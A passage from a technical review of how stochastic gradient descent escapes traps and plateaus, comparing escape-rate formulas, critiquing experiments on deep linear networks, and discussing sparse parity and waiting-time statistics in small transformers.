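where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss at the bottom. The noise is strong in steep directions and nearly absent in flat ones, so it can push a network out of a valley only through a direction in which the loss curves. It is also proportional to the loss itself.

Mori and colleagues checked whether the noise strength is proportional to the loss in a fully connected network trained on small images of clothing and a convolutional network trained on small colour photographs. It was roughly proportional late in training but not early on, because the sensitivities were still changing. The same relation seems to hold for cross-entropy, the loss that language models use, although the derivation covers only squared error.

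A network that fits every training example exactly has no minibatch noise, because the gradient on each example is zero. Azizian and colleagues cite a result by Stephan Wojtowytsch about what he calls noise of machine-learning type. If the global minima form a connected surface on which the noise vanishes, the long-run distribution of the diffusion concentrates on that surface. This makes it hard to explain grokking as an escape driven by minibatch noise, since grokking starts from a network that has already fitted its data. Grokking also occurs in runs that use all the data at every step, which have no minibatch noise.

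In language models, the noise persists because nobody can predict the next word of ordinary text with certainty, so the loss stays well above zero. Huang and Deng describe redrawing some labels at random during training, which keeps the gradients noisy even where the original data give no error. The optimiser also matters. Adam divides its steps by a running estimate of gradient size, so they stay the same size if all gradients shrink by the same factor. The noise in those steps therefore need not fade in proportion to the loss.

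### Three formulas for the wait

How long does an escape take when the noise grows with the loss? In one dimension, each small rise $dL$ on the way up adds $dL/T$ to the exponent of the waiting time, with $T$ taken at that height. Mori and colleagues' noise corresponds to $T = \eta h L/B$, where $h$ is the curvature of the valley along the escape route. Adding up the rises from the bottom, at loss $L_*$, to the pass, at loss $L_s$, gives

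$$\int_{L_*}^{L_s}\frac{dL}{T} = \frac{B}{\eta h}\int_{L_*}^{L_s}\frac{dL}{L} = \frac{B}{\eta h}\,\ln\frac{L_s}{L_*}$$

The height of the barrier has dropped out, and only the ratio of the two losses remains. Mori and colleagues reach the same exponent by running the clock at a speed proportional to the loss, which turns SGD into a particle with constant noise on the landscape $\ln L$. Their full escape rate is

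$$\kappa \approx \frac{\sqrt{h\,|h_s|}}{2\pi}\left(\frac{L_s}{L_*}\right)^{-\left(\frac{B}{\eta h}+1-\frac{n}{2}\right)}$$

Here $h_s$ is the negative curvature at the pass, and $n$ is the number of directions in which the valley has appreciable curvature. The derivation assumes weak noise, one dominant escape route, and steep directions that stay the same throughout the valley.

Suppose two valleys have the same barrier height of 0.25, with $n = 2$ and $B/\eta h = 10$. If the loss at the bottom, $L_*$, is 1, the ratio of the loss at the top of the barrier to $L_*$ is 1.25, and the wait contains a factor of $1.25^{10} \approx 9$. If $L_*$ is 0.1, the ratio is 3.5 and the factor is about 276,000. A formula that depended only on barrier height would give the same answer for both. As $L_*$ goes to zero, the wait becomes infinite, as expected, since there is no noise at a perfect fit.

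The escape rate is much closer to Kramers' law when the remaining loss $L_*$ is large compared with the barrier $\Delta L$. In that case $\ln(L_s/L_*)$ is close to $\Delta L/L_*$, so the rate is again exponential in the barrier height, with temperature $\eta h L_*/B$. A language model at a loss of 2.5 nats behind a barrier of 0.1 nats would be in this range if the formula applied to its loss and optimiser, since the logarithm would be 0.039 and the linear approximation 0.040.

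Mori and colleagues call their result a power law. The escape rate is a power of the loss ratio, with the learning rate in the exponent, so it is still exponentially sensitive to $B/\eta$. Huang and Deng mistakenly describe the result as a power-law dependence on the learning rate.

Experiments support the theory, but only indirectly. Mori and colleagues trained a small network, with ten hidden units, to separate even from odd handwritten digits until its loss settled at about 0.035. They then changed the learning rate, cut the batch size to 10 and timed how long the loss took to rise above various thresholds, averaging over 100 runs. The times followed the predicted power law with $h = 95.6$, measured from the curvature, and $n = 9$, chosen to fit the data after the curvature had suggested a value near 10. With those values, the exponent reaches zero at a learning rate of about 0.03, above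 which the formula predicts that the network no longer stays in the valley. The experiment tested how often noise drives the network uphill, but crossing a loss threshold doesn't show that the network entered another valley, and nobody checked whether it did.

Ibayashi and Imaizumi were interested in sharp valleys, which SGD seems to leave more readily than flat ones. They assume that the loss is exactly quadratic within the valley and that the noise covariance equals the curvature matrix, without Mori and colleagues' factor of the loss. For the mean time to leave the neighbourhood of the minimum they obtain

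$$\mathbb{E}[\tau] \sim \exp\left(\frac{B}{\eta}\,\frac{\Delta L}{\sqrt{\lambda_{\max}}}\right)$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$, the sharpness, is the largest curvature of the valley. Their argument goes through the quasi-potential and does not require SGD to have reached its long-run distribution. That is an advantage, because reaching it may take a number of steps that grows with the number of parameters.

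The square root is doubtful, however. It comes from an action in which the covariance appears as $C^{-1/2}$, whereas the standard action has $C^{-1}$. In a one-dimensional valley, noise of covariance $\lambda$ corresponds to a temperature of $\eta\lambda/2B$, so the exponent should be $2B\,\Delta L/\eta\lambda$, with the full sharpness in the denominator. Making the valley four times as sharp at the same depth then divides the exponent by four, whereas the square-root version would divide it by two. In both versions the network escapes sharp valleys exponentially faster, but the exponents differ by enough to make a numerical forecast unreliable.

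Azizian and colleagues avoid the diffusion and work with the discrete steps of SGD. In place of a squared deviation from the drift, they give every velocity $v$ at every point $\theta$ a cost that depends on the whole distribution of the minibatch gradient $g$:

$$\ell(\theta, v) = \max_p\left\{\langle p, v\rangle - \ln \mathbb{E}\,e^{-\langle p,\, g\rangle}\right\}$$

The action of a path measures how unlikely training noise is to make the parameters follow it. A velocity that typical batches produce adds nothing to the action, one that needs a run of unusual batches adds some, and one that no mixture of batches can produce makes it infinite. The quasi-potential from one stationary point to another is the smallest action of any path between them. For Gaussian noise with the same variance $\sigma^2$ at every point and in every direction, the smallest action is zero for going downhill and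 $2\Delta L/\sigma^2$ for climbing by $\Delta L$.

The 2024 paper uses these costs to find where SGD spends its time after a very long run. The share of time near valley $i$ is proportional to $e^{-E_i/\eta}$, where the energy $E_i$ is the lowest total cost of a set of routes that leads to valley $i$ from everywhere else. If the noise is Gaussian and equally strong everywhere and in every direction, $E_i$ is $2L_i/\sigma^2$ up to a constant, so SGD spends the most time near the lowest valley. With noise of the kind Mori and colleagues measured, $E_i$ depends on depth only through a logarithm, and SGD can spend more time near a flat valley than near a deeper, sharper one. Noise therefore affects which solution SGD spends the most time near, as well as how long it takes to escape from a valley.

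The waiting time is the subject of a second paper, by Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues (2025), *The Global Convergence Time of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Non-Convex Landscapes*. For the mean number of steps before SGD first comes near a global minimum, they prove upper and lower bounds that match in the exponent:

$$\mathbb{E}[\tau] \approx e^{E/\eta}$$

The energy $E$ depends on the starting point and on every trap that SGD is likely to meet. The worked example has three valleys in a row, with the global minimum at one end and SGD starting in the middle. As in Berglund's three-valley landscape, the runs that first fall into the wrong deep valley determine the mean time to reach the global minimum. In 500 simulated runs at each learning rate, the times formed two clusters, one for direct runs and one for runs that entered the wrong valley first. The logarithm of the mean time rose linearly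 with $1/\eta$, close to the predicted slope.

That simulation had two parameters and artificial Gaussian noise. The theorem requires some noise in every direction at every point, and minibatch noise in a large network does not meet this condition. With $N$ training examples, the gradient errors span at most $N-1$ directions, so a network with more parameters than examples has directions with no noise. At a perfect fit, there is no noise in any direction. The paper also notes that for some kinds of network there are proofs that no local minimum is worse than the global one. In those networks $E$ is zero and the wait is shorter than exponential, so a long plateau must have some other cause, such as a saddle.

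### What happens when the learning rate is halved

With the batch size fixed, all three results give the same answer. The exponent doubles, so the leading factor in the wait is squared.

| Result | Leading factor in the wait | The same factor at half the learning rate | Noise assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mori and colleagues | $(L_s/L_*)^{B/\eta h}$ | $(L_s/L_*)^{2B/\eta h}$ | Proportional to the loss and the curvature |
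| Ibayashi and Imaizumi | $e^{B\Delta L/\eta\sqrt{\lambda_{\max}}}$ | $e^{2B\Delta L/\eta\sqrt{\lambda_{\max}}}$ | Proportional to the curvature only |
| Azizian and colleagues (2025) | $e^{E/\eta}$ | $e^{2E/\eta}$ | Any distribution with limited tails, but nowhere zero |

In the valley with a loss of 1 at the bottom, halving the learning rate raises the factor from 9 to 87. Since each step covers half as much time, escape takes about 19 times as many steps. A network that drifts steadily to a threshold would need only twice as many.

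Experiments that vary the learning rate can therefore support the idea of an escape, but they cannot distinguish between these formulas. To do that, a researcher would have to compare valleys with similar barriers but different remaining losses. One way to raise the remaining loss is to randomly mislabel some of the training data, though this would also alter the landscape somewhat.

### Dong's test for a temperature

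The molecules that jostle a grain of dust in water also slow it down, so the ratio between the strength of the kicks and the strength of the friction is the same everywhere and is set by the temperature. This fluctuation–dissipation relation is why Kramers' law can use a single temperature $T$. Dong turned the relation into a test for training settings. Noise counts as a temperature only if it is equally strong in all directions and does not depend on the current parameters, which means it must not fade at the minima of the loss. When these conditions hold, the long-run distribution is proportional to $e^{-L/T}$.

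Dong examined minibatch noise, learning rate, batch size, dropout (which switches off random units during training), weight decay, and combinations of these with time rescaled, and found that none qualified. Part of this conclusion follows without experiment from the structure of minibatch noise, which is uneven and fades with the gradients. The rest comes from experiments on small two-layer transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on a task that requires combining several earlier tokens. The power of the noise differed between networks still on the plateau and networks that had learned the task, by a factor of 2.5 for minibatch noise and 72 for dropout.

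The learning rate matched escape theory least well. After Dong corrected for the fact that a higher learning rate makes everything happen faster, raising it made crossing the barrier steadily harder, by a factor of 60 overall. Dong concludes that the learning rate sets the speed of training and does not act as a temperature. These networks were trained with AdamW, a variant of Adam, and Adam's rescaling changes how the learning rate affects the noise, so the measurement does not show whether the same is true for plain SGD.

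Dong then supplied the missing temperature by adding independent Gaussian noise of size $\sqrt{2T\eta}$ to every parameter at each training step, which satisfies the criterion by construction. On the easiest version of the task, learning was fastest with no added noise. On a harder version, a temperature of about 0.003 shortened the wait by 23 to 41 per cent, while stronger noise lengthened it again because the noise damaged the circuit as it was forming. This is the response expected of a barrier, since a little noise helps the system cross it but doesn't help a network that has hardly any barrier to cross.

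Because the noise failed Dong's test, an engineer cannot read a temperature off the training settings, divide a loss barrier by it and expect the right waiting time. Noise could still drive an escape, because Freidlin and Wentzell's theory covers noise that is uneven and depends on position. Mori and colleagues' noise would fail Dong's test on both counts, yet it has a definite escape rate. Dong's own theory relies on this wider result when it applies the quasi-potential to SGD, under the unproved assumption that the network explores its valley thoroughly before it leaves. The curve that Dong fitted to the added-noise experiment also includes a contribution from the native noise, equivalent to a temperature of about 0.0005. This is in tension with the statement that native training has no thermal help at all. A more cautious reading is that native noise may assist a crossing, by an amount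 that no single setting controls.

### What a forecaster would have to measure

Without a temperature, a forecast of the escape rate needs the quasi-potential. Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Quasi-potential as an implicit regularizer for the loss function*, show that it obeys a differential equation of a type known from mechanics, the Hamilton–Jacobi equation. If $\phi(\theta)$ is the cost of reaching $\theta$ from the bottom of the valley, in units where the wait grows as $e^{\phi B/\eta}$, its standard form is

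$$\tfrac12\,\nabla\phi^{\top} C\,\nabla\phi = \nabla L\cdot\nabla\phi$$

If the noise has unit strength in every direction, the solution is $\phi = 2L$, with the loss $L$ measured from the bottom of the basin, and the forecaster needs to know only the loss. Otherwise the forecaster needs the slope of the loss and the noise covariance everywhere in parameter space that the escape might cross.

Solving the equation on a grid is infeasible for large models. With ten grid points per parameter, three parameters require a thousand points and a billion parameters require $10^{10^9}$. Even at one point, the covariance matrix of a billion-parameter model has about $5 \times 10^{17}$ distinct entries, which would fill a million terabytes at two bytes each. The flatness of the landscape reduces the problem somewhat. Mori and colleagues needed only nine directions in a network of nearly 8,000 parameters,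 because the noise hardly acted in the others. But they measured those directions at the bottom of the valley, and their formula also requires the loss at the pass. Before the first switch, nobody knows where the pass is or what the network on the other side looks like.

Rare batches also make the escape time hard to forecast. The cost in Azizian and colleagues' theory contains the average of an exponential, and the few batches that push hardest in the right direction can dominate that average. If one batch in a million supplies the decisive push, a sample of a thousand batches will almost certainly miss it, and the predicted escape time will be far too long. Zhao and colleagues' two stuck neurons are an extreme case of this problem.

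Measuring the waits is easier than computing them. A researcher can train copies of the network with small batches, where escapes come quickly, and extend the straight line from Ersoy and Wiesner's test to the batch size of the real run. All three formulas predict such a line when only the batch size varies and the noise stays weak. But extrapolating magnifies any error in the slope. The method also requires that the switch has already happened many times in the copies, so it suits small networks that researchers can train repeatedly.

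## A linear network deliberately held in a trap

A deep linear network multiplies its input by several matrices in a row, with no nonlinear step between them. With three layers, it computes $y = W_3W_2W_1x$. The product of the matrices is a single matrix, so the extra layers don't let the network compute anything new, but they change how it learns because the loss depends on products of weights. Theorists like these networks because they can work out the loss landscape exactly. Ersoy and Wiesner used one to test whether minibatch noise can move a network out of a trap they had deliberately put it in.

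### Why weight decay digs a trap for each feature

A feature, in this setting, is a direction in the input that predicts a direction in the output, and its strength $s$ is the corresponding singular value of the correlation between the two. The rank of the network is the number of features it uses. Weight decay gradually evens out the layers until each carries a given feature with the same weight $a$, so that three layers together respond to it with strength $u = a^3$. The loss then splits into a separate term for each feature:

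$$E(a) = \tfrac12\,(a^3 - s)^2 + \tfrac{3\beta}{2}\,a^2$$

The strength of the weight decay is $\beta$, and the factor 3 appears because the penalty applies to three layers. Near $a = 0$, learning a little of the feature lowers the error by about $s a^3$ and raises the penalty by $\tfrac32\beta a^2$. When $a is small enough, the penalty always rises more than the error falls, so weight decay pulls a network that has not started on the feature back to zero. With a single hidden layer, both terms grow as $a^2$. The state at zero is then either the only minimum (if $\beta > s$) or not a minimum, so the network cannot get trapped. *Exact Phase Transitions in Deep Learning* (2022) found this difference between one hidden layer and more. Ladewig, Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Cascading Through the Hierarchy*, extended the analysis to networks with many features.

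They also showed that the traps come in a fixed order. A network that has learned a weak feature but not a stronger one is at a saddle, because it can lower its loss by replacing the weak feature with the stronger one. With $d$ features there are therefore at most $d+1$ stable states, one for each rank from 0 to $d$.

Setting the slope of $E$ to zero gives $\beta = (s-u)\,u^{1/3}$. The right-hand side rises from zero, peaks at $u = s/4$ and falls back to zero at $u = s$. Below the peak there are two solutions: the smaller $u$ is the top of the barrier and the larger is the learned state. They merge in a fold at $\beta = 3(s/4)^{4/3}$. At either solution the height above the trap simplifies to $u(s/2 - u)$, so the learned state is exactly as low as the trap when $u = s/2$, which happens at $\beta = (s/2)^{4/3}$. For a feature of strength 0.8 this gives:

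| Weight decay $\beta$ | Barrier top, $u$ | Learned state, $u$ | Barrier out of the trap | Loss of the learned state relative to the trap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0025 | 0.00000003 | 0.80 | 0.00000001 | 0.32 lower |
| 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.69 | 0.0008 | 0.20 lower |
| 0.295 (equal loss) | 0.064 | 0.40 | 0.022 | Equal |
| 0.32 | 0.093 | 0.34 | 0.028 | 0.020 higher |
| 0.351 (fold) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.040 | 0.040 higher |

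When weight decay is weak, the barrier is roughly $\beta^3/2s^2$, which is close to zero. A trap of any real depth requires weight decay so strong that even the learned state reaches less than half of the feature's true strength. This limits where the mechanism applies in practice. Ladewig and colleagues saw similar jumps in the effective rank of a nonlinear network trained to read handwritten digits, but only under strong weight decay. Below a strength of about 0.02, the singular values no longer showed sudden onsets.

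### The experiment

Ersoy and Wiesner trained a linear network with three layers and a hidden width of 10. They report 170 parameters, although the layer sizes they give imply 140. The training data had 512 examples with two features, of strengths 0.9 and 0.8. They used plain SGD with a learning rate of 0.08, a batch size of 64 and a weight decay of 0.32.

From fresh random weights, the network learned both features within about 10 epochs, or passes through the data. The trapped runs began with networks trained at a higher weight decay. One was trained at 0.361, just above the value at which the weaker feature had vanished. After weight decay was lowered to 0.32, this network kept only one feature for about 5,500 epochs, then abruptly learned the other. A network first trained at 0.43, where neither feature survives, took more than 7,000 epochs to learn the first feature and more than 10,000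 to learn both.

They then timed the escape from the one-feature state at five learning rates between 0.0005 and 0.005, with 50 seeds at each. The logarithm of the mean escape time was nearly linear in batch size divided by learning rate ($R^2 = 0.991$). The slope implied a barrier of 0.15 ± 0.05, about fifty times the 0.003 they calculated along the lowest path. They attributed the gap to the many other directions in parameter space.

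### Recomputing the barrier

The loss function printed by Ersoy and Wiesner omits the factor 3 in the penalty, but their condition for a stationary point and an appendix include it. Without the factor, the top of the barrier at $\beta = 0.32$ lies at $u \approx 0.002$, the barrier is about 0.001 high, and the fold moves to 1.05. With it, the folds for the two features lie at 0.351 and 0.411. They saw the features vanish at 0.36 and 0.42, so they evidently trained their networks with the factor.

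That determines which landscape applies, and in it the supposed trap is the state with the lower loss, because the weight decay of 0.32 is above the weaker feature's equal-loss point of 0.295. The barrier out of this one-feature state is 0.028, and the barrier back into it is about 0.009. Noise of the kind Kramers assumed would therefore keep the network there most of the time and return it quickly whenever it left. The stronger feature does behave as claimed. Its equal-loss point is 0.345, so at a weight decay of 0.32 a network with no features is in a metastable state, behind a barrier of 0.021.

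The figure of 0.003 does not come out of either version. Ersoy and Wiesner place the barrier top at 0.41, which is no stationary point at this weight decay. It is almost exactly where the *learned* state lies at 0.29, one of the other values they plotted. (The caption under the plot of the trapped runs gives a weight decay of 0.03. At that value the learned state would indeed be the better one, but the barrier would be 0.00002.)

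Correcting the barrier reduces the gap to the fitted value from a factor of 50 to about 5. The other directions cannot explain the remaining gap, because in Kramers' law they affect only the prefactor, not the slope. The correction that Ersoy and Wiesner add to the barrier is proportional to the temperature, so dividing by the temperature makes it a constant, which does not affect the slope. A more likely cause is the temperature scale, which they estimated from the total gradient noise over all directions. If only a fifth of the assumed noise acts along the escape route, the fitted barrier will be five times too high.

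The evidence still supports the coexistence of two stable states. Which one the network ends up in depends on where it starts, and the features vanish within 3 per cent of the predicted folds. This is good evidence of hysteresis, but much weaker evidence about how a network moves from one state to the other.

### Five learning rates and one batch size

A lower learning rate lengthens every wait, with or without a barrier. If the wait in epochs were simply proportional to $1/\eta$, fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the wait against $1/\eta$ at the experiment's five learning rates would give $R^2 = 0.91$. Any other power of the learning rate would give the same figure. The reported 0.991 is clearly better, so the data do seem to favour something steeper than a power law. But the test is not demanding, since a power law already scores 0.91, and five points make it hard to distinguish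 between curves.

The slope of the fitted line is less reliable than its straightness. Kramers' law gives the wait as the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate, but Ersoy and Wiesner plotted it in epochs. They point out that every epoch in the sweep has the same number of steps while the learning rate changes tenfold, so equal numbers of epochs do not cover equal times. A tenfold increase in the wait therefore comes from ordinary slowing at smaller learning rates, but the fit includes it in the effect of the barrier.

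The sweep is also hard to reconcile with the main experiment. If the wait is 5,500 epochs at a learning rate of 0.08, the slowdown from smaller steps alone would lengthen it to 88,000 epochs at 0.005 and 880,000 at 0.0005, and an escape law would make both waits far longer still. The trapped runs in the main experiment lasted 20,000 epochs. Unless the sweep ran for vastly longer, the two sets of waits do not follow the same law.

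Varying the batch size at a fixed learning rate would be a cleaner test. *The Orthogonalized Read Is a Removable Training Scaffold for Recurrent Memory* (2026) varied both settings on a memory task and fitted two opposing effects, a benefit that grows with the learning rate and a harmful effect of gradient noise that grows with the square of the learning rate. On a logarithmic scale the two nearly cancelled ($3.04 - 2 \times 1.65 = -0.26$), so an experimenter using a single batch size would have concluded that the learning rate hardly mattered. The noise in that task also hindered the escape.

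### Jumps that go only one way

A more basic difficulty is that minibatch noise hardly acts inside these traps. The gradient for one layer is the error multiplied by all the other layers. If each of the other two layers carries a feature with weight $a$, both the gradient for that feature and its random part contain a factor $a^2$. Corlouer and colleagues derive a similar result for the network's overall response: in a three-layer network, the variance of the noise along a feature is proportional to $u^{8/3}$, which vanishes at $u = 0$. If the layers have lost a feature completely, its gradient is exactly zero on every possible batch, even when the labels are noisy.

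Weight decay pulls a leftover weight $a$ towards zero with strength $\beta a$. At the settings of the main experiment, it shrinks the weight by about 19 per cent per epoch, or by a factor of a billion in 100 epochs. By then the weight is about as small as the computer's rounding errors, and it would have to grow to 0.45 in each layer to clear the barrier. A network at the one-feature minimum should therefore have stayed there. Something other than minibatch noise must have prevented the second feature from vanishing for 5,500 epochs, or brought it back, but the published set-up is not enough to identify it.

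Wang and Jacot (2023) had already proved this asymmetry for matrix completion in *Implicit bias of SGD in L2-regularized linear DNNs*. In matrix completion, a network sees some entries of a table and has to fill in the rest, ideally with the lowest-rank matrix that fits. They proved that, for small enough weight decay and learning rate, SGD can always jump from a state of higher rank to one of lower rank, down to rank 1, and that the probability of jumping back is zero.

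The jump down comes from an improbable run of samples. At each step, SGD draws one known entry at random. If it draws from the same few columns for long enough, weight decay erases the others because no samples maintain them. The wait for such a run can be, in the paper's words, "absurdly large". The guaranteed probability for a 2 × 2 table is $(1/2)^T$, where $T$ is of the order of one over the product of learning rate and weight decay. At the paper's settings, $T$ is around 50 steps and the guaranteed probability is near $10^{-15}$.

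In practice the jumps came much sooner. Wang and Jacot gave a three-layer network the entries 1, 1 and 0.25 of a 2 × 2 table. Setting the missing entry to 4 gives the table rank 1, but plain gradient descent nearly always fills in a small value and stays at rank 2. With SGD, a learning rate of 0.2 and a strong penalty, the network dropped to rank 1 after about 2,000 steps. They saved copies of the network during this run and finished training them under gentle settings. Only the copies saved after the jump got the missing entry right. On a harder table, none of five three-layer networks jumped within 5,000 steps, while all five four-layer networks did, each at a different time.

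These jumps resemble metastable escapes because they are rare, abrupt and driven by an unusual run of batches. They differ from Kramers' picture because they have no return path and favour low rank over low loss. Wang and Jacot conclude that treating SGD as a particle with uniform noise is inadequate for these networks.

This theorem seems to conflict with Ersoy and Wiesner's experiment, since rank falls in the theorem and rises in the experiment. The settings might explain the difference, because Wang and Jacot drew single entries with replacement, whereas Ersoy and Wiesner used batches of 64 and squared error over whole outputs, with a weight decay that may be too strong to count as "small enough". But Wang and Jacot expect their result to extend to ordinary squared error, and the argument from the vanishing gradient does not require small parameters. The corrected landscape also suggests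 that rank should fall, since at 0.32 the lower rank has the lower loss. Ladewig and colleagues cite Wang and Jacot in support of escape by noise, but the result supports only the loss of features.

### Plateaus with no barrier at all

Without weight decay the traps turn into saddles, and the network still produces long plateaus and sudden drops. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved the case with one hidden layer and noise-free training. Its landscape has no local minima apart from the global one. If the two layers start out even, the response to a feature follows

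$$\frac{du}{dt} = 2u\,(s - u)$$

where $t$ is again steps multiplied by learning rate. Growth is proportional to what is already there, so a feature that starts near zero stays near zero for a long time. Solving for the time to reach half strength gives

$$t_{1/2} \approx \frac{1}{2s}\,\ln\frac{s}{u_0}$$

A feature of strength $s = 0.8$ with a starting response $u_0$ of $10^{-6}$ reaches half strength at $t \approx 8.5$, or 8,500 steps at a learning rate of 0.001. It takes about 7.1 units of time to reach a tenth of its full strength and only 2.7 more to reach nine tenths. A feature of strength 0.2 in the same network takes about 30 units to reach half strength, so the loss falls in steps with flat stretches between them. Making $u_0$ another million times smaller roughly doubles the wait for the stronger feature but doesn't change how fast it rises. Saxe and colleagues found the formula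 a reasonable approximation to simulations started from small random weights, even for a network with a nonlinear hidden layer on the same task.

Adding a third layer makes the plateau far longer. The equation becomes $du/dt = 3u^{4/3}(s-u)$, and the wait is roughly $1/(s\,u_0^{1/3})$. With the same numbers, that is 125 units of time instead of 8.5. Once the initial weights are fixed, the wait is deterministic. Minibatch noise is not needed to end it, and in simulations by Corlouer and colleagues, features took longer to learn with noise than without.

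One of Ersoy and Wiesner's experiments probably belongs here. To imitate grokking, they trained a network in the one-feature state on 25 examples, with a weight decay of 0.0025 and a learning rate of 0.1. The error on new data stayed high for about 1,500 epochs and then fell sharply. But they list a batch size of 64, which 25 examples cannot fill without repeats. If the training program used all 25 at every step, as is usual, there was no minibatch noise to drive an escape.

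The network did not need noise to learn the feature. At this weight decay, the barrier for a feature of strength 0.8 is about 10⁻⁸, and its top lies at a weight of 0.003 per layer. If earlier training had left a weight of 0.01 per layer, the network would already be past the top, and the noise-free equation predicts that it would learn the feature after about 1,500 epochs. Rerunning the experiment with a smaller remaining weight would be a simple check. At 0.005 the wait should rise to about 3,900 epochs, and at 0.001, which is below the top of the barrier, a noise-free network would never learn the feature.

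## Tasks that give no credit for a partial solution

In a linear network, each feature learned lowers the loss by itself. In other tasks, the loss stays at the level of guessing until the network has learned every part of the solution. The standard example is sparse parity, where the network receives $n$ random bits and must output whether a fixed set of $k$ of them contains an odd or even number of ones. The input doesn't indicate which $k$ bits matter. Michaud and colleagues' small puzzles were sparse parities with $n = 100$ and $k = 3$.

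### Why part of the answer is worth nothing

Write each bit as $+1$ or $-1$, and let $R$ be the set of relevant bits. The answer is their product:

$$y = \prod_{i \in R} x_i$$

Now take any feature $g$ that the network computes without reading some relevant bit $x_j$. Whatever the other bits are, $x_j$ is $+1$ half the time and $-1$ half the time. Changing its sign changes the sign of $y$ and leaves $g$ as it was, so the two cases cancel:

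$$\mathbb{E}[y\,g] = 0$$

This holds even if $g$ is the product of the other $k-1$ relevant bits. Suppose the network is guessing and training adds a small amount of $g$ to its output. The average loss initially changes at a rate proportional to $\mathbb{E}[y\,g]$, which is zero, so the average gradient gives no credit for finding part of the set. Dong proves the stronger result that no predictor that lacks one of the relevant bits can do better than guessing, however it combines the rest.

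The search therefore takes a lot of computation. Among 50 bits there are 1,225 pairs, 19,600 triples and 230,300 sets of four, and the number of sets of $k$ bits among $n$ grows roughly as $n^k$. A guess with all but one bit right looks exactly like a guess with none right. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) reviews a theorem that a learner making $T$ measurements of averages, each with an error of up to $\tau$, needs $T/\tau^2$ to be at least of order $n^k$. The theorem applies to gradient descent with imprecise gradients.

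The data contain plenty of information, so the difficulty lies in the method. Twenty examples are nearly always enough to identify the three relevant bits out of 50, and Gaussian elimination, the standard school method for solving linear equations, finds them quickly. Neural networks evidently use a different method, because Gaussian elimination fails when some labels are wrong, whereas Barak and colleagues trained networks that found the relevant bits with 49 per cent of the labels flipped.

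### Progress that the loss does not show

Barak and colleagues trained many kinds of network on parities of $k$ bits out of $n$, with $k$ from 2 to 4 and $n$ from 10 to 30. In most runs, the error stayed at chance level for a long time and then dropped suddenly. The number of steps before the drop grew roughly as $n$ raised to a power proportional to $k$. Their measurements contradict the idea that SGD searches at random until it finds the right set of bits, although the runs look that way.

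A blind search is memoryless, so one run in a hundred should succeed within the first hundredth of the mean waiting time. That would be about 10,000 of the million runs, but none succeeded near the start. Runs that began with the same weights but saw different data took similar times, so the wait depended mainly on the initial weights. If neurons acted as separate searchers, adding more would keep shortening the wait, but with three relevant bits among 30 to 50, the waiting time levelled off as the network grew to as many as three million neurons.

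How can the gradient find the set, if no part of it earns credit? The proof above covers features that ignore a relevant bit, but a freshly initialised neuron reads every bit a little. Consider a neuron with equal weights that switches on when most of the bits are $+1$. Apart from a constant, the average push on its weight for bit $i$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,y\,x_i\;\mathbf{1}\{\textstyle\sum_j x_j > 0\}\,\big]$$

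where the last factor is 1 when the neuron is on and 0 otherwise. If bit $i$ is relevant, $y\,x_i$ is the product of the other $k-1$ relevant bits, because $x_i^2 = 1$. If it is irrelevant, $y\,x_i$ is a product of $k+1$ bits. A majority vote is slightly correlated with a product of a few bits, and the correlation weakens as the number of bits grows, so the relevant weights get the stronger push.

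With 51 bits, two of them relevant, the push is 0.056 on each relevant weight and 0.0011 on each of the others. A single example adds random scatter of about 0.7, so it takes an average over about 160 examples to reduce the noise to the size of the relevant push. With four relevant bits, the push on each relevant weight is only 0.0011, and the number of examples rises to about 380,000. In general, the number of examples grows as $n^{k-1}$, where $n$ is the total number of bits and $k$ is the number of relevant ones.

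Training adds up these pushes. After $t$ steps the systematic part has grown in proportion to $t$ and the random part only in proportion to $\sqrt{t}$, so the relevant weights eventually stand out. The loss hardly changes until they do. Barak and colleagues found that the largest change in any weight since the start of training kept rising along the plateau, faster than it would have under noise alone. This steady drift to a threshold can look like an escape from a metastable state.

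They also proved it for a simplified network that multiplies $k$ weighted sums, each over its own block of bits. Without noise, this network has an error of at least 49 per cent for nearly all of its training time and then solves the task. With a suitable learning rate, SGD succeeds on this network even with one example per batch. Their proof for an ordinary two-layer network requires batches of order $n^k$. They leave smaller batches as an open problem, although their experiments succeeded with those too. The case for steady amplification is therefore strongest for large batches.

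Luck in the initial weights can also matter. *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (Edelman, Goel and colleagues, 2023) studied sparse parity with a limited, fixed set of examples. In that setting, a wider network does act as a parallel search, because it is more likely to contain a "lottery ticket" neuron whose starting weights happen to suit the task.

### From clockwork to nearly memoryless

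Dong looked for the opposite case, in which the wait depends on chance during training. Dong trained transformers with two layers and 4 to 16 attention heads, using AdamW and batches of 64. Each sequence in the main task has 64 numbers between 0 and 63. At some positions the next number is the sum of the previous $K$ numbers, modulo 64, and elsewhere it follows a simple random pattern. To predict a sum, the network has to attend to all $K$ earlier positions, and Dong counts each of these as one part of the circuit. The wait ends when accuracy on the sums first passes 50 per cent, compared with 1.6 per cent for random guessing.

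At each level of difficulty, Dong trained 60 networks with different seeds and measured the spread of their waits with a shape parameter, roughly $1/\text{CV}^2$, where CV is the coefficient of variation. The shape is 1 when waiting is memoryless and large when the waits are nearly equal. It was about 220 on the easiest setting (CV 0.07), fell to 2.0 as the task became harder, and levelled off at 1.2 and 1.3 in the two hardest settings (CV about 0.9). Three equally slow steps in sequence would have given a shape of 3, so a single step seems to account for most of the wait.

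These figures are not quite comparable, because the value of 220 describes the whole waiting time, while the later values describe what remains after subtracting an initial delay. Subtracting a delay always raises the CV. For example, if a fixed delay is followed by a memoryless wait of the same average length, the shape is 4 for the whole time and 1 after subtraction. But the change from nearly regular to widely scattered waiting times is far too large to be explained by subtraction alone. With 60 seeds, the CV is uncertain by about 0.13, so a CV of 0.9 is compatible with memoryless waiting.

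Adding heads shortened the wait in the hard settings but made almost no difference in the easy ones. In the hard settings, the wait fell as the number of heads to the power $-1.25$, so four times as many heads cut it by a factor of 5.7, compared with the factor of 4 expected from independent searches. Dong concludes that each head is a separate site where the rare event can happen. Dong rejects the alternative that the network assembles its parts one after another, because it predicted that the number of heads would matter most in the easy settings.

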